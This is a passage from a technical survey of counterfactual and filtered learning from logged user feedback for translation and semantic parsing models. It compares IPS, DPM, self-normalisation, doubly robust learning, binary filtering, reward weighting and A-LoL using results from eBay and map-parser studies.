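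Suppose the old system shows translation A 90% of the time and B 10%, and B always earns a reward of 1. A hundred log entries contain about ten Bs. To evaluate a policy that always shows B, we weight each B by 1/0.1 = 10 and each A by zero. With ten Bs, the estimate is 10 × 10 × 1/100 = 1, which is correct. Without the 10% figure, we could not calculate B's weight. This is why the system in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) stores the probability of each choice along with the input, action and reward.

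The estimate is biased if the new policy can choose outputs that the old one never would, as *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) points out. Outputs that the old policy rarely chose get huge weights, so a few entries dominate the average. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the example of a bot with 20 possible actions that explores at random 10% of the time. For a new policy that agrees with the old one half the time, a million log entries are worth only about 10,000.

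Earlier researchers had used propensities to convert bandit data into supervised data, with guarantees that B2S lacks. Zadrozny's method treats each logged action as a correct label, weighted by reward divided by propensity. Beygelzimer and Langford (2008), in *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels*, changed the label for choices between two actions: if the logged action earned less than 1/2, the other action becomes the label. For $k$ actions, their method runs a knockout tournament of two-way choices. They proved that the resulting policy's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most $k-1$ times the excess error of the two-way classifier, and that no conversion to two-way classification can have a better guarantee. With ten actions and an excess error of 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.09. With $30{,}000^{100}$ possible outputs, the guarantee is useless because rewards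 never exceed 1. Treating each token as a separate choice doesn't help, because the factor over $T$ steps becomes $k^T$, which is just as large.

### Deterministic propensity matching

In a deterministic log, the propensity is 1 for each logged output and 0 for every other output. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler put the 1 into the IPS formula and call the result deterministic propensity matching (DPM):

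$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DPM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$$

DPM training increases the average, over the log, of reward times model probability. This average is no longer an unbiased estimate of the expected reward, because it leaves out the other outputs the model might produce. In effect, DPM gives every unrated output a reward of zero, so any logged output with a reward above zero counts as better than the unrated ones, however bad it is.

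Consider the earlier example of three logged translations, each of a different sentence:

| Logged translation | Reward | Probability under the current model |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The DPM objective is now (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.06)/3 = 0.13. It reaches its maximum of 0.50 when the model gives all three translations a probability of 1. If the model gave the poor translation a probability of 0 instead, the objective would be 0.47, so training pushes the model towards repeating the poor translation every time. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) proved in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that both DPM and IPS have this flaw.

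DPM also can't directly lower the probability of a bad output. If the poor translation had a reward of exactly 0, its term in the objective would be 0, and training would have no direct effect on its probability.

### Baselines and self-normalisation

The simplest remedy for both problems is to subtract a reward baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, the average in this log, the poor translation's reward becomes negative, and training pushes that translation down. In on-policy training, a baseline only reduces noise. Here it changes what the model learns to maximise, because

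$$(r_t - b)\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) + b = r_t\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) + b\,\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)\big)$$

On the right-hand side, everything the model might produce instead of the logged output gets a reward of $b$, so DPM with a baseline values unrated outputs at $b$ rather than zero. This is often more realistic, but it can still be wrong. If a sentence is so hard that the best translation the model can produce gets a reward of 0.3, a baseline of 0.5 moves probability from that translation to worse ones. In the eBay study, Kreutzer and colleagues subtracted a running average of past rewards whenever they used DPM.

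Self-normalisation divides by the model's total probability on the logged outputs:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_t r_t\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, proposed it for logs with known propensities, to prevent a problem they call propensity overfitting. The result is a weighted average of the logged rewards. In the example it is 0.40/1.2 = 0.33, and making the poor translation more likely now lowers it. The gradient is

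$$\nabla_\theta \hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)\,(r_t - \hat V_{\mathrm{SN}})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

Self-normalisation therefore acts like a baseline that equals the current weighted average, and this baseline rises as the model improves. Once the poor translation has probability 0 and the other two have probability 1, the average is 0.7. The middling translation is now below average, so training lowers its probability too, even though it may be the best possible translation of its sentence.

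The objective reaches its maximum of 0.9 whenever the good translation is the only logged one with any probability, even if that probability is just 0.001. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler proved that this collapse is possible in general, and suggest stopping training early, when results on a separate validation set are best. They also warn that nothing controls where the freed probability goes. It may go to outputs worse than the logged one, which would make the new system worse than the old one.

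Self-normalisation, which divides by a correction, is a standard tool for evaluating policies from randomised logs. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) argues that subtracting a correction works better for this purpose.

### One-step-late reweighting

For a neural network, full self-normalisation takes a lot of computation, because each update requires the model's current probability for every output in the log. Normalising over a small batch instead works poorly. With a batch of one, the formula reduces to $r\pi/\pi = r$, which doesn't depend on the model, so the gradient is zero.

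Lawrence and Riezler proposed one-step-late reweighting for their map parser. It uses a batch of $m$ examples for the numerator and the entire log for the denominator, but calculates the denominator with parameters $\theta'$ from an earlier point in training:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{OSL}}(\theta) = \frac{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_{\theta'}(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

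They recalculated the denominator at each validation step, every 100 updates. They write that this keeps all the desirable properties of normalising over the log, but their gradient formula contradicts this. The denominator doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is DPM's gradient divided by a positive number, and following it still raises the poor translation's probability. Only the size of the step changes, so any advantage over plain DPM must come from better step sizes, not from discouraging bad outputs.

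### Doubly robust learning

A baseline gives every unrated output the same value. A more ambitious approach is to train a reward model $\hat r(x, y)$ on the log and use it to estimate what each unrated output would have earned. For a deterministic log, the objective is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\big(r_t - \hat r(x_t, y_t)\big)\,\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) + \sum_{y} \hat r(x_t, y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x_t)\Big]$$

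The estimate for the logged output cancels because it appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. This leaves the actual reward for the logged output and the estimated reward for every other output. Training can now favour a translation that no customer has seen, and it shifts probability from a poor translation to those for which the reward model predicts a better result.

This is a version of the doubly robust estimator, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) applied to logs with exploration. It is called doubly robust because the estimate is accurate if either the reward model or the propensities are accurate. The bias is the average product of the two errors, so if the reward model is off by 0.2 everywhere and the propensities by 10%, the bias is 0.02.

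On a deterministic log, only one of these protections is left. The true propensity of an unrated output is zero, so no logged reward can correct the reward model's estimate for that output, and the model's full error remains. Strehl and colleagues had run into this problem when they trained a model to predict clicks from 35 million advert displays and let it choose freely among all the adverts. The model made implausible choices and scored zero in their test, whereas a policy limited to adverts that had already appeared on the page did better than random choice.

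The reward model doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful, though. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler used one that was off by about 15 BLEU points on individual sentences from TED talks, although its average over the whole log was off by only 0.67. Their best method combined this model with self-normalisation. On eBay's star ratings, by contrast, the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults.

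The sum over all possible outputs is also impossible to compute exactly. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler limited it to the 1,000 most likely translations of each sentence, and the eBay researchers sampled five.

### How the updates compare with B2S

All these methods update the model by adding up the gradients $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$ of the logged outputs, each with its own multiplier. Doubly robust learning also adds similar terms for unrated outputs. The table gives the multipliers for the three translations, where $\bar\pi = 0.4$ is the average model probability over the log. Only the signs and the proportions within a row matter.

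| Method | Multiplier | Good | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPM | $r\pi$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| DPM with a baseline of 0.5 | $(r-b)\pi$ | 0.04 | 0 | −0.24 |
| Self-normalised DPM | $(r-\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}})\pi/\bar\pi$ | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.35 |
| One-step-late DPM, just after a refresh | $r\pi/\bar\pi$ | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| B2S with a threshold of 0.8 | 1 or 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPM pushes the middling translation up almost three times as hard as the good one because the multiplier includes the model's own probability, which varies widely for long outputs. If a model gives each token of a 20-token translation a probability of 0.9, the whole translation has a probability of 0.12. At 0.7 per token, the probability is 0.0008, and DPM's multiplier is 150 times smaller for the same reward. A model trained with DPM therefore learns very slowly from well-rated outputs to which it gives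 a low probability, even though it could learn the most from them. The eBay researchers reduced the problem by replacing the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean, which would be 0.9 and 0.7 in these two cases.

B2S doesn't have this factor, because its loss uses the logarithm of the probability. It therefore gives full weight to an unlikely five-star translation, which is a disadvantage if the rating was a mistake. Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Counterfactual Learning from Human Proofreading Feedback for Semantic Parsing*, also switched to logarithms when they had separate feedback for each token. The resulting method, which they still call a form of DPM, is cross-entropy training on the tokens that users marked as right.

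B2S avoids raising the probability of low-reward outputs, as long as the threshold excludes them. It also avoids the collapse that self-normalisation allows, because its loss becomes infinite if the probability of any kept output falls to zero. But like plain DPM, it never directly lowers the probability of a bad output.

B2S also learns only from outputs that the old system chose. To do better than the old system, the new model has to apply what it learned from well-rated outputs to other inputs. But if the new model starts out worse than the old system, just copying the logged outputs can improve it a great deal, even if the ratings are pure noise.

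## Did the conversion work on logged translations and map questions?

Scores rose in both of the 2018 studies that named and tested the conversion, but the ratings contributed almost nothing to the gain at eBay. The eBay model had not been trained on product titles, while the system that produced the log translated them every day, so the model could improve just by copying the log. In the map-parser study, the model being trained had produced the log itself, so it had less to gain from copying.

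### Could shoppers judge the translations?

eBay's 69,412 rated titles had about 148,000 star ratings between them. To check these, Kreutzer and colleagues asked three bilingual experts to rate a balanced sample of 1,000 titles again. The rank correlation between the experts' average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05, so there was no relationship at all.

The experts hardly agreed with each other either. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.12, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Three other annotators had the easier task of accepting or rejecting shoppers' ratings. They reached a kappa of 0.45 and accepted 42.3% of a balanced sample of 2,000 ratings, mostly the high ones. They would probably have accepted a larger share of the whole log, since more than half of its titles averaged five stars.

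When shoppers and experts disagreed, the shoppers may sometimes have been right. One seller offered bean seeds in three varieties, "Yellow Berggold, Purple King and Green Top Crop". Shoppers gave the Spanish title one star and the experts gave it 4.66. But the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" from the purple beans to the green ones, errors that could well matter to someone buying seeds. Shoppers also weren't told what the stars meant, and Kreutzer and colleagues could not rule out that some were rating the photo, the product or their purchase.

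In a follow-up study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) examined whether more careful collection gives better ratings. They had 16 students rate 800 translated sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale. Agreement between the students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23. It rose to 0.28 after the researchers corrected for differences in how students used the scale, and to 0.51 when they kept only the eight students who were most consistent on repeated sentences. When a different group chose the better of two translations, agreement was 0.24, or 0.39 after similar filtering, so comparisons were no more reliable than ratings.

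Training directly on the 800 rated translations raised a translation model's BLEU score from 27.0 to 27.5, and reinforcement learning with a reward model raised it to 28.1. Replacing the ratings with noise-free scores computed from reference translations gave similar results, 27.5 and 28.2. But the reward model had also learned from 90,000 other translations with computed scores, and none of the reported runs used shuffled ratings, so it's hard to tell how much the students' ratings contributed. Dropping the less consistent students improved agreement a lot but left the translation model's score at 28.1.

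### Training on the eBay log

eBay's starting model had learned from 2.7 million sentence pairs, from sources such as European Parliament proceedings and film subtitles. It scored 28.38 BLEU on a test set of 1,000 product titles.

Most of the conversion runs used a mixed objective, which adds a second term to cross-entropy. For each title, the current model samples five translations, and a program scores each one by its sentence-level BLEU against the logged translation. Training then shifts probability towards the samples with higher scores. Written as a quantity to maximise, the objective is

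$$\lambda \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_t) \;+\; \sum_{t}\sum_{y \in S(x_t)} q_\theta(y \mid x_t)\,\mathrm{BLEU}(y, y_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the logged translation, $S(x_t)$ is the set of five samples, $\lambda$ is the weight of the cross-entropy term, and $q_\theta$ is the model's probability for each sample, flattened by an exponent and rescaled so that the five sum to one. The logged translation serves both as a target to copy and as the standard for judging samples. The star rating doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only in deciding which titles enter the training set.

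| Training | Titles used | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 28.38 |
| DPM on star ratings | all | 28.19 |
| DPM on shuffled star ratings | all | 28.19 |
| Doubly robust learning with self-normalisation | all | 28.41 |
| Plain cross-entropy | all | 31.98 |
| Mixed objective | all | 34.47 |
| Mixed objective | random subset | 34.16 |
| Mixed objective | five-star titles only | 34.35 |

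Kreutzer and colleagues wrote that the conversion "proved to be very hard to beat", and it outscored the counterfactual methods by about six points. But the random subset, which had the same number of titles as the five-star set, did practically as well. The full log, including every badly rated title, did best, so the model had learned from translations of product titles regardless of their ratings. None of the differences between the three mixed-objective runs was statistically significant.

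The production system's translations were good training data. In a separate experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues trained the same starting model by plain cross-entropy on 62,162 titles with reference translations. It gained 3.34 points, which puts it at 31.72, slightly below the 31.98 reached by training on logged machine translations. Training one model on another's outputs is now called distillation, and it explains the eBay result better than learning from feedback does.

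It also helps to explain why DPM gained nothing. Because of its reward baseline, DPM raised the probability of some translations and lowered that of others. If the ratings are noise, these changes roughly cancel and the model doesn't learn to imitate the production system. The six-point gap therefore mostly reflects whether the model learned to copy that system, and is weak evidence about which method uses ratings better. DPM's learning rate was also a thousand times smaller than the conversion's.

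DPM can learn with these settings if the reward is informative. In a simulation, Kreutzer and colleagues had the starting model translate titles and used each translation's BLEU score against the reference as the reward. DPM reached 30.19, compared with 28.20 when they shuffled the rewards, and doubly robust learning with self-normalisation reached 31.11. The star ratings are therefore the most likely cause of the failure on the real log. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence later cited that log as a case where noise in human feedback may prevent learning altogether.

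The published results don't include the strict form of the conversion, which would be plain cross-entropy on only the five-star titles. On the full log, the second term of the mixed objective accounts for 2.5 of the 6.1 points gained.

### Search queries as feedback

eBay had another source of feedback in its search box. When a shopper types a query in Spanish, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products and shows their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicks on a title, the log stores the query along with the title in both languages. Kreutzer and colleagues removed entries where translation had left the query unchanged, and entries where the English title lacked more than 90% of the translated query's words. This left 164,065 entries, 15% of the original collection.

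Filtering the search log helped no more than filtering had with the star ratings. The filter kept the 61,965 entries in which the translated title contained every word of the query. Training on these with the mixed objective gave 34.17 BLEU, compared with 34.13 for a random subset of the same size and 34.39 for the whole search log.

The queries were more useful as a word-level reward. One shopper searched for a bicycle lock with the word "candado" (padlock), but the translated title used "cerradura", which usually means the lock on a door. A program can look for the shopper's word in any translation the model samples. This gets around the main limit of bandit feedback, which covers only the translation the shopper was shown.

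Kreutzer and colleagues therefore gave each word in a sampled translation a reward of 1 if it matched a word in the query, allowing for small spelling differences, and 0 otherwise. They kept the cross-entropy term because without it the model would have learned to produce only query words.

They measured the effect by query recall, which is meant to capture how much of the query appears in the translated title:

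| Source of the translations | Query recall |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.96 |
| Mixed objective, star-rating log | 62.92 |
| Mixed objective, search log | 63.21 |
| Production system (the logged translations) | 65.33 |
| Mixed objective with word-level reward | 68.12 |

Copying the production system accounts for about 17 of the 22 points gained, and the word-level reward accounts for the other five. Adding the reward took the model past the production system, which copying alone had not done.

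A gain in query recall is unsurprising because the reward measures nearly the same thing. The independent evidence of improvement is weaker. BLEU rose only from 34.39 to 34.52, while the translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to reach the reference, fell from 47.94 to 46.91 (lower is better). The starting model had translated a set of make-up brushes as "galletas de maquillaje" (make-up biscuits). With the word-level reward, the model learned the correct word, "brochas", from shoppers' queries. In the same title, however, it translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation.

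### The map parser

Asking people for correct answers to map questions can be as impractical as asking them for correct queries. To answer "How many hotels are there in Paris?", a worker would have to count 951 hotels. Lawrence and Riezler instead used a program to fill a feedback form with up to eight kinds of statement about each query, covering details such as the town, the type of place, the distance and the compass direction. Users answered yes or no to each statement and could hover over a map tag to read its definition.

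For the question "how many towns north of Heidelberg", the form listed the correct town and type of place, but gave the direction as south. A user who spots this can reject the direction and accept the other statements. The program then traces each judgment back to the query tokens that produced the statement, so the parser gets feedback on parts of its output. Nine users took 16.4 seconds per form on average, and most forms took less than ten seconds.

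The parser had learned from 2,000 questions with correct queries. It then produced a query for each of 1,000 new questions. The researchers discarded five invalid queries and gave each of the other 995 to one user. Users marked every statement as right for 531 queries, which became the training set for B2S.

Lawrence and Riezler also built a simulated log of 22,765 questions for which they had the correct queries. They counted a logged query as correct only if it was identical to the reference query, and 46.27% (about 10,500) were. For token-level rewards, they counted a token as correct if the reference had the same token in the same position.

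The table shows F1 scores averaged over three training runs. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of non-empty answers that were correct. One point corresponds to at most 20 of the 2,000 test questions.

| Method | Human log | Gain | Simulated log | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting parser | 57.45 | – | 57.45 | – |
| B2S | 57.79 | 0.34 | 63.22 | 5.77 |
| DPM | 58.04 | 0.59 | 61.80 | 4.35 |
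| DPM, one-step-late reweighting | 58.01 | 0.56 | 62.91 | 5.46 |
| Token-level rewards | 58.11 | 0.66 | 63.85 | 6.40 |
| Token-level rewards, one-step-late reweighting | 58.44 | 0.99 | 64.41 | 6.96 |

The paper's text reports larger simulated gains for B2S (6.24) and the last method (7.45), but these don't match the scores in its tables.

On the human log, the gain from B2S was not statistically significant, and only token-level rewards with reweighting did significantly better than B2S. On the simulated log, B2S did significantly better than plain DPM but worse than both token-level methods.

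B2S and plain DPM learn from the same queries here, since DPM also ignores those with a reward of 0. But DPM weights each query by the probability the parser gave it, so it learns less from correct queries with low probability. This may be why it did worse than B2S on the simulated log. On the human log, the weighting would give some protection against unlikely queries that a user had approved by mistake. DPM did slightly better than B2S there, but the difference was not significant.

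The simulated log was cleaner and 23 times larger than the human one, so we can't tell from these results whether B2S gained so little from human feedback because the feedback contained mistakes or because there was too little of it. Users passed 53% of queries, while 46% passed the exact-match test. A query can differ from the reference and still return the right answer, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean users were too lenient.

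### Why partly correct outputs matter

Comparing B2S with token-level rewards shows how much partly correct queries help. Without reweighting, Lawrence and Riezler's token-level method trains on everything B2S uses, plus the correct parts of queries that B2S discards. Adding these parts raised the score by 0.63 points on the simulated log and 0.32 on the human log, though only the first gain was significant. Reweighting added another 0.56 points on the simulated log, but this wasn't a significant improvement over token-level rewards alone.

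A filter that keeps only entirely correct outputs discards many correct tokens. Suppose a model gets each token right 97% of the time, independently of the others. Only 54% of its 20-token outputs are entirely correct, and the filter discards the other 46%, even though about 93% of their tokens are right. With 40 tokens, only 30% of outputs pass. The filtered training set therefore favours short outputs, and the model trains less on the long ones, which it gets wrong most often.

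The parser mostly needed to learn individual map tags. Lawrence and Riezler looked at the test questions that their best method answered correctly but the starting parser did not. A better tag accounted for 90% of these corrections in the human-feedback experiment and 87% in the simulated one. For a question about the closest florist, for example, the parser switched from the tag for retail land to the tag for a florist's shop. Feedback on a tag can be useful even when another part of the same query is wrong.

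The same is true of phrases in a translation. In Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*, researchers at eBay proposed asking users to highlight the correct part of a translation. The loss is cross-entropy with a weight $w_j$ of 1 for highlighted words and 0 for the others:

$$-\sum_j w_j \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)$$

The model doesn't learn to produce the other words, but it still sees them as context for the highlighted ones.

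No dataset of such highlights existed, so Petrushkov and colleagues simulated them. A translation model trained on general text produced translations of new sentences, and a program highlighted the longest sequence of words each one shared with its reference translation.

| Feedback | English–Spanish BLEU | German–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.7 | 30.6 |
| None, but trained on all its own translations | 35.6 | 31.4 |
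| Whole sentences with over a third of words correct | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Longest correct chunk | 38.8 | 32.3 |

In English–Spanish, training on its own unfiltered translations improved the translator by 2.9 points. Keeping only the better sentences, which is B2S with a lenient threshold, added just 0.6. Highlighting the correct chunk added 3.2. The differences in German–English were smaller but followed the same order.

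One example is the German word "vorüber", which means "over" in "the crisis is over". The starting translator got it right in only three of nine training sentences. After training on highlighted chunks such as "is over", it translated a new sentence correctly, while the model trained without feedback wrote "The crisis is above all."

The simulated highlights were almost free of mistakes. When half of the highlighted words were wrong instead, the English–Spanish score fell to 35.6, the same as with no feedback. Missing highlights did much less damage. The score was still 38.1 when only half of the correct words were highlighted.

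Real people's marks gave smaller gains. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten students, most of them studying translation, marked wrong words in German translations of TED talks. Correcting a sentence took them about five times as long as marking it. They often disagreed about which sentences had more errors (alpha of 0.20). Still, training on about 1,000 marked sentences raised BLEU from 23.9 to 24.4 when the loss left out the words marked wrong, and to 24.6 when it lowered their probability. Random marks gave 24.1, so the students' marks carried information despite the low agreement. But turning the marks into a single score per sentence gave 24.5, so knowing where the errors were added very little in this case.

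A written comment can be more informative still, because it may explain how to fix an error. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to use such comments from chatbot conversations and found that they helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual evaluation hides the benefit. In their tests on real conversations, a large model fixed 89% of the problems with the user's comment and 70% without it. When only the answer written with the comment fixed the problem, a judge model preferred it just 34% of the time. However, another model was used to label problems as fixed, and on real conversations its labels agreed only weakly with those of human checkers (a kappa of 0.24).

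### Why the test needs a random subset

Training on a filtered log can improve a model even if the ratings are useless, because the model sees new kinds of input and may be copying a better system. Comparing the result with the starting model doesn't separate these effects from the effect of selection. Comparing it with training on the full log doesn't isolate selection either, because the filtered set is smaller and may do worse for that reason alone. A random subset of the same size has the same kind of inputs from the same system, so if the filtered set does better by more than chance, the selection is responsible. On eBay's data, the difference between the filtered set and the random subset was 0.19 BLEU for the star ratings and 0.04 for the search log.

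Lawrence and Riezler report no such control for the parser. Their parser had produced the log, so it couldn't have learned from a better system. But Petrushkov and colleagues' translator also trained on its own outputs and improved without feedback, so part of the parser's 5.77 points could have come from training on more questions. That part was probably small, since more than half of the queries in a random subset of the simulated log would have failed the exact-match test.

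Whether the conversion worked also depends on the baseline. eBay already had the production system, so a new model that only matches it is of little use to the company. Kreutzer and colleagues don't give a BLEU score for that system. The models that copied it had slightly lower query recall, and only a model trained with the word-level reward surpassed it. The parser's improvements are easier to interpret because the starting parser was also the system that users had rated.

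Random controls are just as informative for large language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) scored 62,562 reasoning examples for structure and trained a model on the best 15,607. The paper had predicted that these would beat a random selection of the same size by more than two points, but the chosen examples gave an average score of 69.5 and the random ones 69.0. The full set also gave 69.5. It calls the random run "a control we should have run first". *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared random selection with five ways of choosing examples by difficulty, and random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. Half of the data was usually enough to match the full set, which suggests that many examples were redundant.

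But comparing against a random subset can also be a weak test. eBay's experiment compared a set of only five-star titles with a random subset in which 55% of the titles also had five stars. Even accurate ratings might have made little difference if most of the other titles were nearly as good. A stronger test would train one model on the 29,348 titles that averaged less than five stars and another on the same number of five-star titles. If the two models scored the same, it would be hard to argue that the stars were useful for choosing training data.

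## Is it better to weight or label outputs by reward than to discard the bad ones?

eBay's five-star filter discards the title for the USB car charger, which averaged 4.56 stars, just as it discards a title with one star. An engineer with a fixed log has other options. The loss can weight each output by its reward, so that 4.56 stars count for almost as much as five. The reward can go into the prompt as a label, and at test time the prompt asks for a high one. Or the loss can contrast good outputs with bad ones and push the bad ones down.

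With pass/fail rewards, weighting by reward is the same as filtering, so the choice between them matters only when rewards come in grades.

### The same three outputs under each loss

Suppose a log contains three translations of the same sentence: a good one (G) with a reward of 0.9, a middling one (M) with 0.5 and a poor one (P) with 0.1. In the table, $\pi(G)$ is the model's probability of G. The last column gives the probabilities of G, M and P in a model that minimises the loss exactly.

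| Method | Loss | Exact result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with a threshold of 0.8 | $-\log \pi(G)$ | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Reward as weight | $-0.9\log \pi(G) - 0.5\log \pi(M) - 0.1\log \pi(P)$ | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| Exponential weight, $e^{r/0.2}$ | $-90\log \pi(G) - 12.2\log \pi(M) - 1.6\log \pi(P)$ | 87%, 12%, 2% |
| Reward minus a baseline of 0.5 | $-0.4\log \pi(G) + 0.4\log \pi(P)$ | no minimum |
| Reward in the prompt | $-\log \pi(G;\,0.9) - \log \pi(M;\,0.5) - \log \pi(P;\,0.1)$ | 100%, 0%, 0% when the prompt asks for 0.9 |
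| Contrast of G with P (DPO) | $-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(G)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(P)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(P)}\right)$ | no minimum |

DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the two rows without a minimum, the loss keeps falling as the poor translation's probability approaches zero.

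The filter looks better than weighting in the exact results, with an average reward of 0.90, compared with 0.84 for exponential weights and 0.71 for plain reward weights. But the filter uses only one translation in three, and a real network has to generalise from its training data to new sentences.

Weighting also resembles filtering. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*, point out that copying examples can have the same effect as weighting them. An output with a reward of 2.3 goes into the training set twice with probability 0.7 and three times with probability 0.3. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this means keeping each output with a probability equal to its reward. On average, reward weighting is therefore equivalent to filtering with a new random threshold for each output.

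Plain reward weights depend on where the reward scale starts. If we add 9 to every reward, the exact result becomes 35%, 33% and 32%, which is almost the same as training on the unfiltered log. Exponential weights depend on $\beta$ but not on where the scale starts, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

Putting the reward in the prompt effectively postpones the filtering until test time. If a model fits the labelled data exactly, prompting it with a reward of 0.9 will produce only outputs that earned 0.9 in the log. But unlike a model trained on filtered data, it also trains on the other outputs, so it can learn vocabulary and grammar from them while their labels distinguish them from the good ones. The prompt can also specify a higher reward than any in the log, although the result isn't guaranteed to be sensible.

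### An early comparison with PPO

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared three of these methods with PPO on a model with 8 billion parameters in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected about 100,000 responses, a third of them from the model itself and the rest from existing datasets. They scored every response with a reward model and rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

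The filter kept responses with scores above 0. The weighted loss used weights of $e^{r/5}$. The third method, named Decision Transformer after an earlier technique for control problems, put the score in front of each response during training. At test time, the prompt included a target score of 5.0, although most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. PPO used the same prompts but generated new responses.

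GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 prompts from 1 to 10, and the researchers ranked the answers to 100 prompts by hand.

| Method | GPT-4 rating | Place in human ranking | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.45 | 4 | – |
| Filter | 6.05 | 3 | 52.5 |
| Exponential weights | 5.62 | 5 | 89 |
| Reward in the prompt | 7.06 | 1 | 90 |
| PPO | 7.02 | 2 | 730 |

Reward labels and PPO effectively tied. The paper's abstract puts the labels ahead, but their lead was only 0.04 points, and PPO was ahead on one of the two prompt sets. The labels did clearly affect the model's output. Asked how to manage time better, the model wrote a list of tips when the score was 5.0 and a request for Python code about a differential equation when it was −5.0.

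Hu and colleagues thought that the filter and the weights might need more tuning. The weights may have done so badly because they differed too little. With $\beta = 5$, a response with a score of 2.5 counts only 2.7 times as much as one with −2.5, so the run was close to plain fine-tuning on the whole mixture, including the bad responses. This experiment is therefore weak evidence against reward weighting in general.

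The human ranking also favoured full answers, since people judged richness, clarity and friendliness but not truth. When asked whether job creation or technological progress should come first, the model with weighted training answered only "Technological progress". The comparison of computing time is dated too. PPO took eight times as many GPU hours as reward labels, but Hu and colleagues describe their PPO system as in its early stages.

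### A separate bar for each prompt

A single reward threshold doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. A reward of 0.3 may be excellent for one prompt, while 0.6 may be poor for another. A-LoL (Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL) therefore compares each output's reward with the reward the model usually gets on the same prompt.

One of its predecessors, GOLD, needed no outside reward. In *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), Pang and He trained on reference texts but multiplied each token's loss by the current model's probability for that token. This concentrates training on references that the model is already fairly likely to produce. To keep the weights stable, they computed them with a periodically updated copy of the model and set a minimum weight. They calculated each token's reward from the starting model's probabilities for that token and the next few.

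Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, adapted GOLD to an outside reward for the whole output. The update then multiplies the gradient by the reward and the model's own probability, which makes it a token-by-token version of DPM. Their own method, A-LoL, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on all the training responses by cross-entropy. The result is the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and later training starts from it.
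2. Treat each response as a single action and score it with a reward model.
3. Freeze the reference model and attach a small network to its last layer. Train this network to predict, from the prompt alone, the reward of the reference model's own responses. The prediction is the value estimate $V(x)$.
4. Calculate the advantage of each training response, $A(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$, and discard the responses for which it is negative.
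5. Train on the others with the update

$$A(x,y)\;\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The fraction is the importance weight. Clipping keeps it between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, because the loss can fluctuate wildly otherwise. Training also draws responses with a large advantage more often. Since the advantage also multiplies the update, a response with twice the advantage has about four times the influence.

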